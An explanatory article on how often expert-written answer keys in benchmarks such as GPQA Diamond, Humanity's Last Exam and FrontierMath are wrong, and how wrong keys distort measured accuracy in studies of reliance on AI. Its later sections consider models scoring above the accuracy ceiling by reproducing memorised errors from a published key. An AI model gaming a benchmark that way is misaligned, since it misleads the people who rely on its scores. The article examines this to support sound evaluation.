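# Errors and disputes in expert-written answer keys, and what they do to studies of reliance on AI

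## What does it show when a second expert disagrees with the key?

In a hidden-answer study, participants judge answers that they cannot check themselves, often from an AI. Researchers score those judgments against an answer key, the set of answers that the study counts as correct, which the participants do not see. Experts often write the key, and where they make a mistake, the study can mark a good judgment as wrong.

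One direct way to test an answer key is to have a second expert answer the questions without seeing it. GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a well-documented case. David Rein and colleagues built it to measure AI models on problems that outsiders cannot solve by searching. Skilled non-experts with web access reach only 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks model scores. GPQA therefore suits hidden-answer studies, but few non-specialists can tell whether its key is right.

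### GPQA's validators

An expert wrote each question and its keyed answer. Two other experts in the same field, the expert validators, then answered the question without seeing the key. Across all submitted questions, the validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, a disagreement rate of 35%.

GPQA takes this to mean that up to 35% of the questions might contain mistakes, but expects the true figure to be lower. The questions are hard, and two people in one subfield may know different things, so some validators will have answered a sound question incorrectly. The team read the validators' written responses and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the validator admitted or described their own mistake after seeing the keyed answer. Counting those cases as agreements adds just under 9 percentage points, which brings the agreement rate to 74% and leaves 26% as mismatches.

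Most people who use GPQA today use a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. A question got into Diamond if both validators matched the key, or if one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. (Artificial Analysis lists the 65% figure beside Diamond, but it belongs to the unfiltered pool.) This filter can still let through a flawed question, because a validator can choose the keyed option for a bad reason or for one the writer never had in mind. The GPQA paper therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. The upper figure assumes that every question that passed the filter is sound, while the lower is the agreement rate for the whole pool and assumes that the filter did not help. The paper's guess is that mistaken agreement is rare and the true share lies toward the upper end of the range, but it presents this as an intuition, not a measurement. The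 only test it identifies is to have writers and validators discuss each question together to find out whether they understood it in the same way.

An expert can also agree with the key when the question itself contains errors. After the release, critics on Twitter picked out a physics question about the depolarizing channel, a standard model of noise acting on a quantum state. Physicists describe such a channel with a set of matrices called its Kraus operators. The question wrongly attributed these operators to the state instead of the channel, and one of the coefficients was also wrong. The first validator admitted making a careless mistake, accepted the keyed answer, and remarked that a solver could have reached it by elimination, checking which options met the conditions that the operators must satisfy. The second validator caught the wording error and proposed a correction, but the team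 did not make it because they revised questions only once, after the first validator's review. A physicist who wrote to the team after publication could still tell that the keyed answer was right, using linearity and completeness (roughly, the requirement that probabilities continue to add up to one).

So a question can have a faulty text and a correct key. The range of 74% to 100% is for the share of questions that are sound. The key error rate is the share of wrong keys, meaning questions whose keyed answer is wrong although a correct answer exists, so it may well be lower than the share of questions with any fault.

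### Who made the mistake?

Take questions that each have one right answer, and suppose for now that writers and validators err independently. The key is wrong with probability e and the validator with probability v. If both are wrong they may still have picked the same wrong option; let c be the chance of that. Key and validator then disagree when the validator misses a sound key, when the validator is right about a wrong key, and when both are wrong in different ways:

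disagreement rate = (1 − e)v + e(1 − v) + ev(1 − c)

When the key to a four-option question is wrong, a validator who errs at random picks the keyed answer a third of the time, so c = 1/3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same baseline for AI models. The invented cases below show the number of events per 100 questions under these assumptions.

| Key error e | Validator error v | Validator misses a sound key | Validator is right about a wrong key | Both wrong, differently | Disagreements |
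|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 35% | 0% | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 15% | 25% | 21.25 | 11.25 | 2.5 | 35 |

The disagreement rate that GPQA reports could come from a flawless key, a key that is wrong on more than a third of its items, or something in between. This is because the formula multiplies out to e + v − ev(1 + c), so swapping the key's error rate, e, with the validators' error rate, v, doesn't change the result. If the keys are wrong 25% of the time and the validators 15%, the disagreement rate is again 35%.

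With two raters and no gold standard, different combinations of error rates fit the data equally well, so collecting more questions would not help to identify the true rates. The same problem arises in *Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*, a genetics paper that compares statistical tests without knowing the truth. A third rater makes it possible to estimate the rates, provided that the raters err independently.

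Information from outside the count can help decide between the rows of the table. GPQA's validators admitted mistakes in nearly 9% of their answers. If those admissions are right, they rule out the middle row, which assumes perfect validators, and the same formula puts e at no more than about 27%. But the admissions are weak evidence because the validators made them after reading the official answer, and some may have deferred to a writer who was wrong.

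In medicine, later evidence sometimes shows which expert was closer to the truth. Alves and Cunha (2018), in *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology*, compared 153 outside reports on MRI scans for endometrial cancer with second readings by specialists at a cancer centre in Lisbon. The two readings disagreed on 58 scans, or 37.9%, close to GPQA's figure. For 41 of the 58, tissue later supplied a definitive diagnosis, which was closer to the specialist's reading in 31 cases and to the first reader's in 10. A study that had used the specialists' readings as its key would have marked the first reader wrong on all 41, even though the first reader was closer in about a quarter of them. The tissue evidence is also imperfect, because Alves and Cunha suspect that some tumours grew during a wait for surgery of up to four months, so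 that a first report which overstated the cancer had become accurate by the time of the operation.

The split can also be far more lopsided than in Lisbon. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* (Lysack, Hoy and colleagues, 2013) reports pathology results for 30 patients who had surgery for head and neck cancer. A specialist's second reading had changed the cancer stage in 17 of them (57%, compared with a disagreement rate of 38% in Lisbon), and pathology confirmed 16 of the changes. The first report was right in 12 of the 30 cases and the second in 28, which implies that the first reader was right in none of the 17 and that neither reader was right in one of them. The split was therefore 16 to 0 in the second reader's favour, compared with 31 to 10 in Lisbon. One reason is that many of the original reports in the surgical group had left the extent of the tumour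 undetermined, so the "disagreement" was often with a reader who had given no firm answer.

GPQA's answers can't be checked against a pathology result, but other experts have since taken the test. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that in 2024 the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*. These experts therefore disagreed with the key on about 30% of questions that had already passed a filter for expert agreement. Either the filter left many wrong answers in the key, or capable experts miss about three in ten sound questions this difficult.

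AI models' scores suggest that the experts were usually wrong when they disagreed with the key. By October 2026 the best model matched Diamond's key on 96.3% of questions, by Artificial Analysis' count. If a quarter of the key's answers were wrong, a model could match that many only by reproducing most of the wrong ones, either because it had the same misconceptions as the writers or because it had been trained on the published key. Both are possible, but the simpler explanation is that nearly all the key's answers are right, in which case nearly all of the experts' 30% disagreement with the key was their own error.

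That leaves a few questions on which strong models disagree with the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of test items to look for suspect labels in a large collection of benchmarks. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered, or 3.6%, slightly below its overall rate of 4.6%. On these six, weaker models answer almost at random and stronger ones converge on an option other than the keyed one. A wrong key would produce that pattern, but so would a well-made wrong option, so the audit doesn't show whether the key or the stronger models are right. GPQA's writers designed their wrong options to attract people who know a fair amount but not enough.

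### When agreement misleads

Two experts who disagree on any question in a test cannot both have a perfect score, but two who agree on every question may both be entirely right or entirely wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic of evaluation on this asymmetry. It matters for Diamond because filtering for agreement relies on evidence that logically rules nothing out. Such a filter works only to the extent that the experts' errors are independent.

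If the validators' errors are independent, keeping only the questions on which two validators both match the key removes nearly all the wrong keys. In the invented case with e = 15%, v = 25% and c = 1/3, 85 of every 100 questions have sound keys, and both validators match the key on about 48 of those (85 × 0.75²). Each validator matches a wrong key with probability 0.25 × 1/3, or 1 in 12, so both match it with probability 1 in 144, which leaves about 0.1 of the 15 wrong keys. Wrong keys therefore make up roughly 0.2% of the questions kept.

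A shared error occurs when two parties make the same mistake for the same reason. If half of the wrong keys rest on a misconception that both validators also hold, all 7.5 of those keys pass the filter, and wrong keys make up about 14% of the surviving set. Having two more experts check every question has then removed 37 of the 85 sound questions and lowered the key error rate only from 15% to 14%.

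The warning signs point the wrong way, too. In this second version the disagreement rate is 28% where it used to be 35%, which a study would probably take as good news. Raise the validators' error rate on the other questions to a third, so that disagreement is back at 35%, and wrong keys make up 17% of the filtered set, more than before anyone filtered it. Each validator trips over some sound questions and none of them trips over the shared misconception, so the filter concentrates it. (The arithmetic exaggerates a little. It lets every validator stumble afresh, whereas real validators tend to stumble on the same hard questions, and more of the easy sound ones would survive.)

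How much of this goes on among real experts? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation for two judges who each accept or reject a claim. With error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and a correlation ρ between their errors, both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

and this can never exceed the error rate of the better judge. For error rates of 10% and 5%, independence gives 0.5% and complete overlap gives 5%. That is a tenfold difference with no change in either judge's accuracy, and someone who sees only the two judges' verdicts has no direct view of ρ.

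Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap in AI models. For human experts, the most direct evidence comes from materials science. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) had ten experts choose one electronic band structure from each of the same 200 pairs, then compared their choices with those of a numerical score. If each expert had followed the score except for independent errors, any two experts would disagree at the rate e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁), where e₁ and e₂ are the rates at which each departs from the score. This is the disagreement formula given earlier with c = 1, because two people who are both wrong must give the same answer when there are only two options. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this formula predicts, which means that their departures from the score tended to fall on the same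 items.

Difficulty can explain at least part of that count, since many experts will get a hard comparison wrong together. Okabe and colleagues accept that the count alone does not establish a shared criterion, and base their argument on the size of the gap after adjusting for difficulty. They also conclude that the experts were responding to something real that the score left out. When several validators disagree with an answer key in the same direction, they may share a misconception or the key may be wrong, and the pattern of answers is the same in both cases.

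Work on forecasting suggests roughly how much experts' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, compared with about 0.77 for the three AI models it tested. Even modest correlations matter when people treat unanimity as proof. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time are unanimously wrong on one item in 20 million if they err independently, and on one in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2. The two papers measure correlation differently, and correlation raises the chance of a unanimous error much less with two validators than with 14. But validators who learned a subject from the same textbooks as the question writer could easily share more errors than forecasters do.

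c can also be far from chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that AI models that fail a legal question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that this overlap is greatest among the more accurate models. These figures can't go straight into the formula because they describe how often models match one another, rather than a human-written key. They do show that c should be assumed to be at least about a third for questions with tempting wrong answers.

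Counting shared errors requires checking the cases where the experts agree. This is possible on a tiny scale for the head and neck cancer patients, because pathology covered all 30 of them. The two readers gave the same stage in 13, and pathology contradicted both in one of those, an 84-year-old woman with mouth cancer. Both readers had reported no spread to the lymph nodes, but pathology showed some. In Lisbon, Alves and Cunha report tissue results only for the disagreements, so the number of errors among the 95 agreed readings is unknown. Checking only the discordant cases is called *discrepancy analysis*. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of how to assess medical tests without a gold standard, reports that methodologists advise against it because it yields biased estimates. GPQA's correction from 65% to 74% is one-sided in the same way. It turns some mismatches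 into agreements but doesn't check whether any matches were shared mistakes.

### What the rate bounds

A validator's disagreement with the key is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction with published research. FutureHouse used such contradictions to estimate that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, have wrong or misleading answers, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Still, as long as each question has one right answer, the key or the validator must be wrong wherever they differ. The writers' error rate, e, and the validators' error rate, v, must therefore add up to at least the disagreement rate, whether or not the errors are independent. At a disagreement rate of 35%, at least one of the two error rates is 17.5% or higher.

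People usually want more than that. They want to read the rate as a ceiling on e, as GPQA's makers did with their "up to". Whether they may depends on a simple balance. Disagreements consist of wrong keys that the validator rejected and sound keys that the validator missed. Wrong keys consist of those that the validator rejected and those that the validator endorsed. The rejected ones appear on both sides, which leaves

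disagreement rate − e = sound keys missed − wrong keys endorsed

with both terms on the right as shares of all questions. The rate is an upper bound on e exactly when validators miss sound keys at least as often as they endorse wrong ones. With independent errors and c = 1/3, this holds for any key that is less than 75% wrong. Only shared errors are likely to upset it.

By this test, GPQA's raw 35% has a decent margin as an upper bound on e. Validators admitted to missing sound keys in nearly 9% of their answers, so the bound fails only if they endorsed wrong keys in more than that. The adjusted 26% is less secure because the adjustment subtracts those admitted misses, which are the known part of the margin. If the validators had admitted every miss, the remainder would consist only of the wrong keys they caught, which is a lower bound on e. The 26% lies somewhere between that lower bound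 and an upper bound, so the 74% that GPQA uses as the bottom of its range for Diamond is a reasonable guess but not guaranteed.

The margin consists of validators' mistakes, so better validators shrink it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15% of keys are wrong, that validators share the misconception behind two-thirds of those, and that on everything else they err independently only 5% of the time, with c = 1/3. They then disagree with the key on about 9% of questions, well below the 15% that have wrong keys. Lysack and colleagues cite a study in which neuroradiologists with the same advanced training differed on only 2% of scans. That low rate may well reflect their skill, but shared blind spots from their training could also produce it. A third neuroradiologist from the same programme could not tell which explanation was right.

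## How often are expert-written answers wrong?

Comparing an answer key with another expert's answers gives only a wide range for the key's error rate. Audits can give a better estimate, because auditors spend longer on each question, look up published evidence, or debate the answer with the person who wrote the question. Audits of well-known question sets have found faults in 5% to 42% of the questions. The rates vary partly because correct answers are much harder to write for some sets than for others. They also depend on the audit, and two audits of the same set can report rates that differ by a factor of eight.

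MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an older and easier question set, provides a useful baseline. Its multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from school to professional level, and were collected by students from material freely available online. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 of the questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. This count includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers, so the share with a wrong answer in the key is lower. Errors were far more common in virology, where they affected 57% of the questions checked.

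### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is much harder. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI drew its 2,500 public questions from submissions by nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' article in Nature, contributors competed for a prize pool of $500,000 and had to supply a detailed rationale with each answer. AI models attempted each question first. If the models failed, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field commented on the question, and a second round of review picked the best questions.

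*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions given to its reviewers, which excused them from verifying a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. A specialist can confirm some hard answers that quickly, for instance by checking the right reference. For the others, the answer key depends largely on the judgment of the person who wrote the answer.

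To check the writers' answers, the organisers recruited students from leading American universities to work through samples of the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the writer and the organisers discussed it until they agreed, and the organisers used the results to revise the set. Phan and colleagues put the remaining rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of a few hundred questions, chance could move that figure by four or five percentage points in either direction.

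FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reported a much higher figure in 2025. It had tested its agents on the exam's biology and chemistry questions and found some of them puzzling, so it compared the answers with published research. The Decoder reports that it combined human review with AI-backed analysis. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only questions in the two fields, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. That margin accounts for sampling error, but not for checkers misreading papers or for errors in the papers themselves.

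FutureHouse blamed how the organisers collected the questions. Contributors had to write ones that the best AI models would get wrong, and FutureHouse believes this produced trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. The five-minute rule made it easy for such questions to pass review.

One of its examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. The writer presumably chose it because it is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, and physicists first made it in 2002. FutureHouse objects that only five atoms of it have ever existed and that theory predicts a solid, not a gas. Some chemists also think it is too reactive to count as noble, and published accounts of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, do not treat it as part of terrestrial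 matter. Anyone persuaded by these objections would probably answer radon.

Whether the key is wrong here depends on what "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter" mean. Two chemists could accept the same facts and still give different answers, so this is more a disputed item than a wrong key. In another of FutureHouse's examples, the key is more clearly wrong, provided that FutureHouse and an independent expert have read the relevant American pharmacy standard correctly. The question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the keyed answer is one hour. They read the standard as allowing one hour for vials only, so the contents of an ampoule have to be used immediately.

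A third example shows the limits of checking answers against the literature. The keyed answer to a question about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, is that the adults have been seen feeding on nectar, and the question's writer cited several papers that recorded this. FutureHouse could not find them. It did find a study of related insects whose stomachs contained aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. This is decent evidence against the key, but failing to find a paper is weaker evidence than finding one that contradicts the answer, and a rare observation in an obscure journal would be easy to miss. Checking is harder still because the exam's rules call for questions that people cannot look up and allow answers based on unpublished research, so some correct answers will have no support in print.

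The organisers responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found expert disagreement on about 18% of them. Phan and colleagues argue that this rate is in line with other expert-level benchmarks, and that even physicians often disagree about complex health questions. They attribute most of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's to different rules for flagging a question. Their rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough, a rule they regard as close to FutureHouse's.

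The comparison with other benchmarks is a weak defence, since their answer keys may be just as bad. The argument about physicians is better, though it does little to defend the chemistry questions. The point about the decision rule is the strongest of the three. The two sides disagree about whether one objection is enough to count an answer as faulty, but they seem to mostly agree about how often an expert will object, since the organisers' 25% under the single-dissenter rule is only just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range.

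Neither rule gives the true rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of keys are wrong. Two reviewers check every question, and each of them spots a wrong key 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 10% of the time, independently of the other. Out of every 100 questions they would flag:

| Rule | Wrong keys flagged | Sound keys flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 9.6 | 17.1 | 26.7 |
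| Both must object | 6.4 | 0.9 | 7.3 |

The single-objection rule catches nearly every wrong key, but it gives almost three times the true rate because most of the questions it flags are sound. Requiring both reviewers to object gives too low a rate because it misses more than a third of the wrong keys. FutureHouse's 29% may therefore overestimate the share of wrong keys, and the organisers' 18% could be too high or too low. Both sides also had a stake in the result. An agent that relies on published papers loses marks wherever the key departs from them, and the organisers were defending their own exam.

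### FrontierMath

Answer keys in mathematics ought to be more reliable, because a proof can settle disputes that a literature search cannot. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, often a large whole number, and a program marks the submissions. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, and that second reviews of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They describe this rate as comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

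That estimate turned out to be far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but it waited for a full human review before changing any scores. After that review, it released a second version in June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

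Chance in drawing the 2024 subsample can't explain the difference. If 42% of the problems had contained errors that a second reviewer would notice, a random sample of 20 would have included one or none only about 3 times in 10,000, and a larger sample would have shown such a low error rate even less often. Epoch AI has added problems since 2024, and those could have been worse than the early ones. But it corrected or removed a slightly smaller share of the problems in Tier 4, an expansion set of exceptional difficulty (19 of 50, or 38%), than in Tiers 1 to 3 (128 of 300, or 43%).

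The most likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors in the problems they read. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Reading the writer's solution to see whether it seems right is much quicker, but the reader can easily accept the same false step as the writer. The marking program can't catch these errors because it only compares submissions with the stored answer. If that answer is wrong, the program rejects every correct solution.

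Testing the models of 2024 could not expose the errors either. None of the six that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems, so a problem with a wrong key looked like the hundreds that the models failed because they were too hard. Once stronger models could solve a large share of the set, a confident answer that differed from the key became a reason to recheck the key.

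The 42% covers every problem in which Epoch AI addressed an error. It is not a key error rate, because some corrections may have changed a problem's wording but not its answer. The figure of about a third from May was for errors that Epoch AI called fatal, and is probably closer to the share of problems whose keyed answer was wrong or that had no valid answer. Most of the faults could be repaired. Epoch AI removed fewer than 2% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but 14% of those in Tier 4, where fixing a problem may take as much work as writing a new one.

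In its June newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI announced that the second version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of the leaderboards. Some of that increase must come from corrections to the answer key, because a model that solved a problem with a wrong key got no credit until Epoch AI fixed the answer. Correcting a key tends to widen the gap between strong and weak models, because the models that solve the most problems gain the most, while a model that can't solve a problem fails it under either key. It can also change the order of two models with similar scores, if one of them had solved more of the problems with wrong keys.

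### Why estimates for the same set differ

FrontierMath is the clearest evidence that estimated error rates depend on how thoroughly the answers are checked. Its estimate rose from about 5% to 42% as checking became more thorough, even though the field and many of the problems stayed the same. A quick audit that finds few errors is therefore weak evidence that an answer key is good. It is harder to dismiss a high error rate found by thorough checking, at least where the auditors can prove the correct answer.

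Where they can't, the rule for deciding when an answer counts as wrong matters more. Changing that rule moved the organisers' estimated error rate for Humanity's Last Exam by seven percentage points within a single review. If any objection is enough, the rate will also rise as more reviewers join, even if the answer key stays the same. If five reviewers each wrongly and independently objected to 10% of the correct answers, 41% of those answers would receive at least one objection.

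Disagreement with the answer keys seems to depend less on the field than one might expect. The organisers found 18% disagreement in biology, chemistry and health, compared with 15.4% in the exam as a whole, a difference small enough to be chance. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. If every other field had a rate of 18%, the rate in mathematics would be about 12%, so its keys probably had problems too. The virology questions in MMLU show that a single subject can still be far worse than the rest, though there are only 100 of them, so one unreliable source could account for many of the errors.

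The audits also count different things. MMLU-Redux includes badly worded questions in its count, FutureHouse looked for contradictions with published papers, the exam's organisers measured disagreement among experts, and Epoch AI counted the problems it had to repair or remove. None of these measures is the share of questions with a wrong answer key, and the difference can be large. If a third of FutureHouse's contradictions were matters of definition, like the one over oganesson, about 19% of those questions would have wrong keys instead of 29%.

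### How selecting for difficulty concentrates errors

Question writers are more likely to make mistakes on hard questions, and the way difficult question sets are selected further raises the share of wrong keys. For Humanity's Last Exam, a question went forward to human review only if AI models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. This filter removes many sound questions because models answer them correctly. It removes hardly any questions with wrong keys, because a model passes one only if it gives the same wrong answer as the writer.

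The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose, as an illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 had wrong answer keys and that no model's answer ever matched one. All 3,500 of those questions would have gone on to the reviewers, and they would have made up about 27% of the 13,000.

More generally, let e be the share of submissions with a wrong key and s the share of sound questions that pass the filter. If every wrong key passes, then

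share of wrong keys after the filter = e / (e + (1 − e)s)

The smaller s is, the worse the result. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 invented submissions, of which 50 have wrong keys.

| Sound questions that the filter removes | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 86% | 133 | 50 | 27% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |
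| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

The third row is close to the case of Humanity's Last Exam. The last two rows show the effect of applying the same rule with better models. When a model can solve nearly every sound question, few questions remain except those with wrong keys. A new exam that has to be too hard for the models of late 2026 would therefore need much more careful checking than one that had to be too hard for those of 2024.

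These are not estimates of how many wrong keys the exam had. Nobody knows the error rate among the submissions, and the 70,000 attempts probably covered fewer than 70,000 separate questions, since a contributor could revise a question and try again. Revision may well have added errors, because a contributor who keeps changing a question until every model fails will sometimes succeed by introducing a mistake rather than by making the question harder.

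The assumption that models never match a wrong key is also too strong. Models can make the same mistake as the writer, and on multiple-choice questions they can pick the keyed option by luck. If they had matched half of the wrong keys, the share of wrong keys after the filter would be about 13% instead of 27%. Lucky matches are much less likely when the model has to write its own answer, as it does for about three-quarters of the public set.

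After the filter, expert reviewers cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers took the final set. This lowers the share of wrong keys only if reviewers reject questions with wrong keys more often than sound ones. If questions with wrong keys were half as likely to pass review as sound ones, the illustrative 27% would fall to about 16%. If reviewers could not tell the two apart in five minutes, the share would stay at 27%.

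Choosing questions that non-experts fail has the same effect. GPQA's Diamond subset keeps only questions that most non-experts got wrong, although it also requires experts to agree with the key, which has the opposite effect. Researchers who run hidden-answer studies have good reason to select questions this way, because their participants must not be able to work out the answers themselves. They might try the questions on a few non-experts first and drop the ones that people get right. A non-expert who gives the correct answer to a question with a wrong key will be marked wrong, so the question will stay in the study.

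The effect is usually smaller than with AI models, because non-experts solve fewer of the sound questions, so the filter removes fewer. If it removes half of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 10% (second row of the table). With four options, non-experts who guess will also match some of the wrong keys, and if they match a quarter of them, the share rises only to about 7%.

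## How does a wrong key limit the accuracy a study can measure?

An answerer who gets every question right still loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. If 10% of the keyed answers are wrong, a perfect answerer scores 90%. This score is the accuracy ceiling, 1 − e, where e is again the key error rate. Wrong keys can also give undeserved marks to people who choose the same wrong answer as the question writer.

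Let a be the answerer's true accuracy and m the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. Assume for now that the answerer does equally well on questions with sound keys and questions with wrong ones. There are then two ways to earn a mark: to be right where the key is sound, or to make the writer's mistake where it isn't. Measured accuracy, A, is the sum of the two:

A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em

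The value of m depends on the question format. A two-option question has only one wrong answer, so m = 1. With four options and random errors, m = 1/3. When people write their own answers, m is close to zero unless they share the key writer's misconception.

The formula rearranges to A = em + a(1 − e − em), so each extra point of true accuracy adds only 1 − e − em points to the score. The table shows the effect when 10% of keys are wrong.

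| Format | m | Perfect answerer scores | Pure guesser scores | A true gap of 10 points shows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1 | 90% | 50% | 8.0 points |
| Four options | 1/3 | 90% | 25% | 8.7 points |
| Written answers | 0 | 90% | 0% | 9.0 points |

Errors in the key lower the score of someone who answers every question correctly, but guessers score the same on average as they would under a perfect key. With two options per question and 10% of the key wrong, the gap between these scores shrinks from 50 percentage points to 40.

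In a hidden-answer study, the compression reduces statistical power. The number of participants needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If the spread of scores stays the same, a study that measures a difference of 8 points when the true difference is 10 needs about 56% more participants.

### Recovering true accuracy

If e and m are known, the formula can run backwards:

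a = (A − em) / (1 − e − em)

In an invented example, participants score 80% on four-option questions and m = 1/3. Their true accuracy is 83.9% if 5% of keys are wrong, 88.5% if 10% are wrong, and 93.8% if 15% are wrong. Estimates of e for real question sets are often less certain than this range of 5% to 15%, so the corrected accuracy needs a wide range around it. At e = 20% the formula gives exactly 100%, and for any higher e it gives an impossible value, which means that the estimate of e is too high or that an assumption has failed.

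The assumption most likely to fail is that participants' errors are independent of errors in the key. Writers and participants tend to find the same questions hard, so a participant will often do worse where the key is wrong. For example, a participant who is right on 80% of all questions might be right on only half of the 10% with wrong keys, and therefore on 83.3% of the others. Their measured accuracy would be 76.7%, which the inverse formula would convert to 84.6%, nearly five points above the true 80%.

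This problem is worse when the answerer and the key's writer share a misconception. If all the answerer's mistakes on the wrongly keyed questions match the key, the measured accuracy is 80%. That is also the true accuracy, because the undeserved marks exactly offset the marks lost to wrong keys. The correction wrongly raises it to 88.5%. A study that applies the correction should therefore report the raw score as well.

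A second version of the formula needs no assumption about independence. Let s be the answerer's accuracy on questions with sound keys, and r the share of wrong keys that the answerer matches. Then

A = (1 − e)s + er

It is less convenient, because r is usually unknown, but it shows how a score can pass the ceiling.

### Scores above the ceiling

Under independence, nobody can expect to score above 1 − e. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a general result of this kind for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. It assumes that, for items of the same true category, errors in the labels are independent of the classifier's answers. In the second formula, though, an answerer with s = 1 and r = 1 scores 100%, by giving the correct answer where the writer did and the writer's wrong answer everywhere else.

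People and models can match some of a key's errors, because the errors are often predictable. A GPQA author explains in a post on an NYU blog that question writers may rely on common misconceptions or make obvious typing errors. An AI model may also have seen the published key in training. In each case, a score above the ceiling is a sign of some kind of skill, but the extra marks come from agreeing with errors.

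Some researchers estimate the highest score their labels can support before they interpret a result. *TamilEOT* (2026) trains models to detect when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn. It estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right, based on 197 clips that one listener checked, and warns that a model that scored much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scores 86.1%, so wrong labels do not yet limit the result.

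One way to look for copied errors is to correct the key and score the same answers again. A model that had memorised the old key should lose marks on the corrected items. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did this for a task in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. GPT-5.5 gained marks on 190 of the 211 items whose labels changed and lost marks on 5, so it was clearly not reproducing the old labels on those items. However, models proposed the corrections before experts decided on them, so a wrong label that all the models had learned to reproduce would have been less likely to come up for review.

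### GPQA Diamond near its limit

The NYU post argues that a question set with many mistakes can still be very useful. As long as models score below the ceiling, higher scores indicate greater knowledge of science, provided that models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to reproduce the writers' mistakes. Above the ceiling, further gains come increasingly from predicting those mistakes. A faulty set therefore loses some range at the top, but results from before models reached the ceiling remain valid.

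The post uses the adjusted expert agreement rate of 74% as the ceiling for the unfiltered GPQA questions, though this only roughly approximates 1 − e. Its author expected GPQA Diamond to measure real ability well above 74%.

Models have since tested that prediction. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first on Diamond at 96.3%, or 96.1% at a different setting, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. Rearranging the second formula gives the smallest share of wrong keys that a model with 96.3% must have matched, even if it answered every sound question correctly:

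| Share of Diamond keys that are wrong | Smallest share of wrong keys the model matched |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 26% | 86% |

The lower rows are hard to believe unless the key was heavily memorised. If only a few percent of the keys are wrong, the author was right that most of the rise from 74% to 96% reflected knowledge of science.

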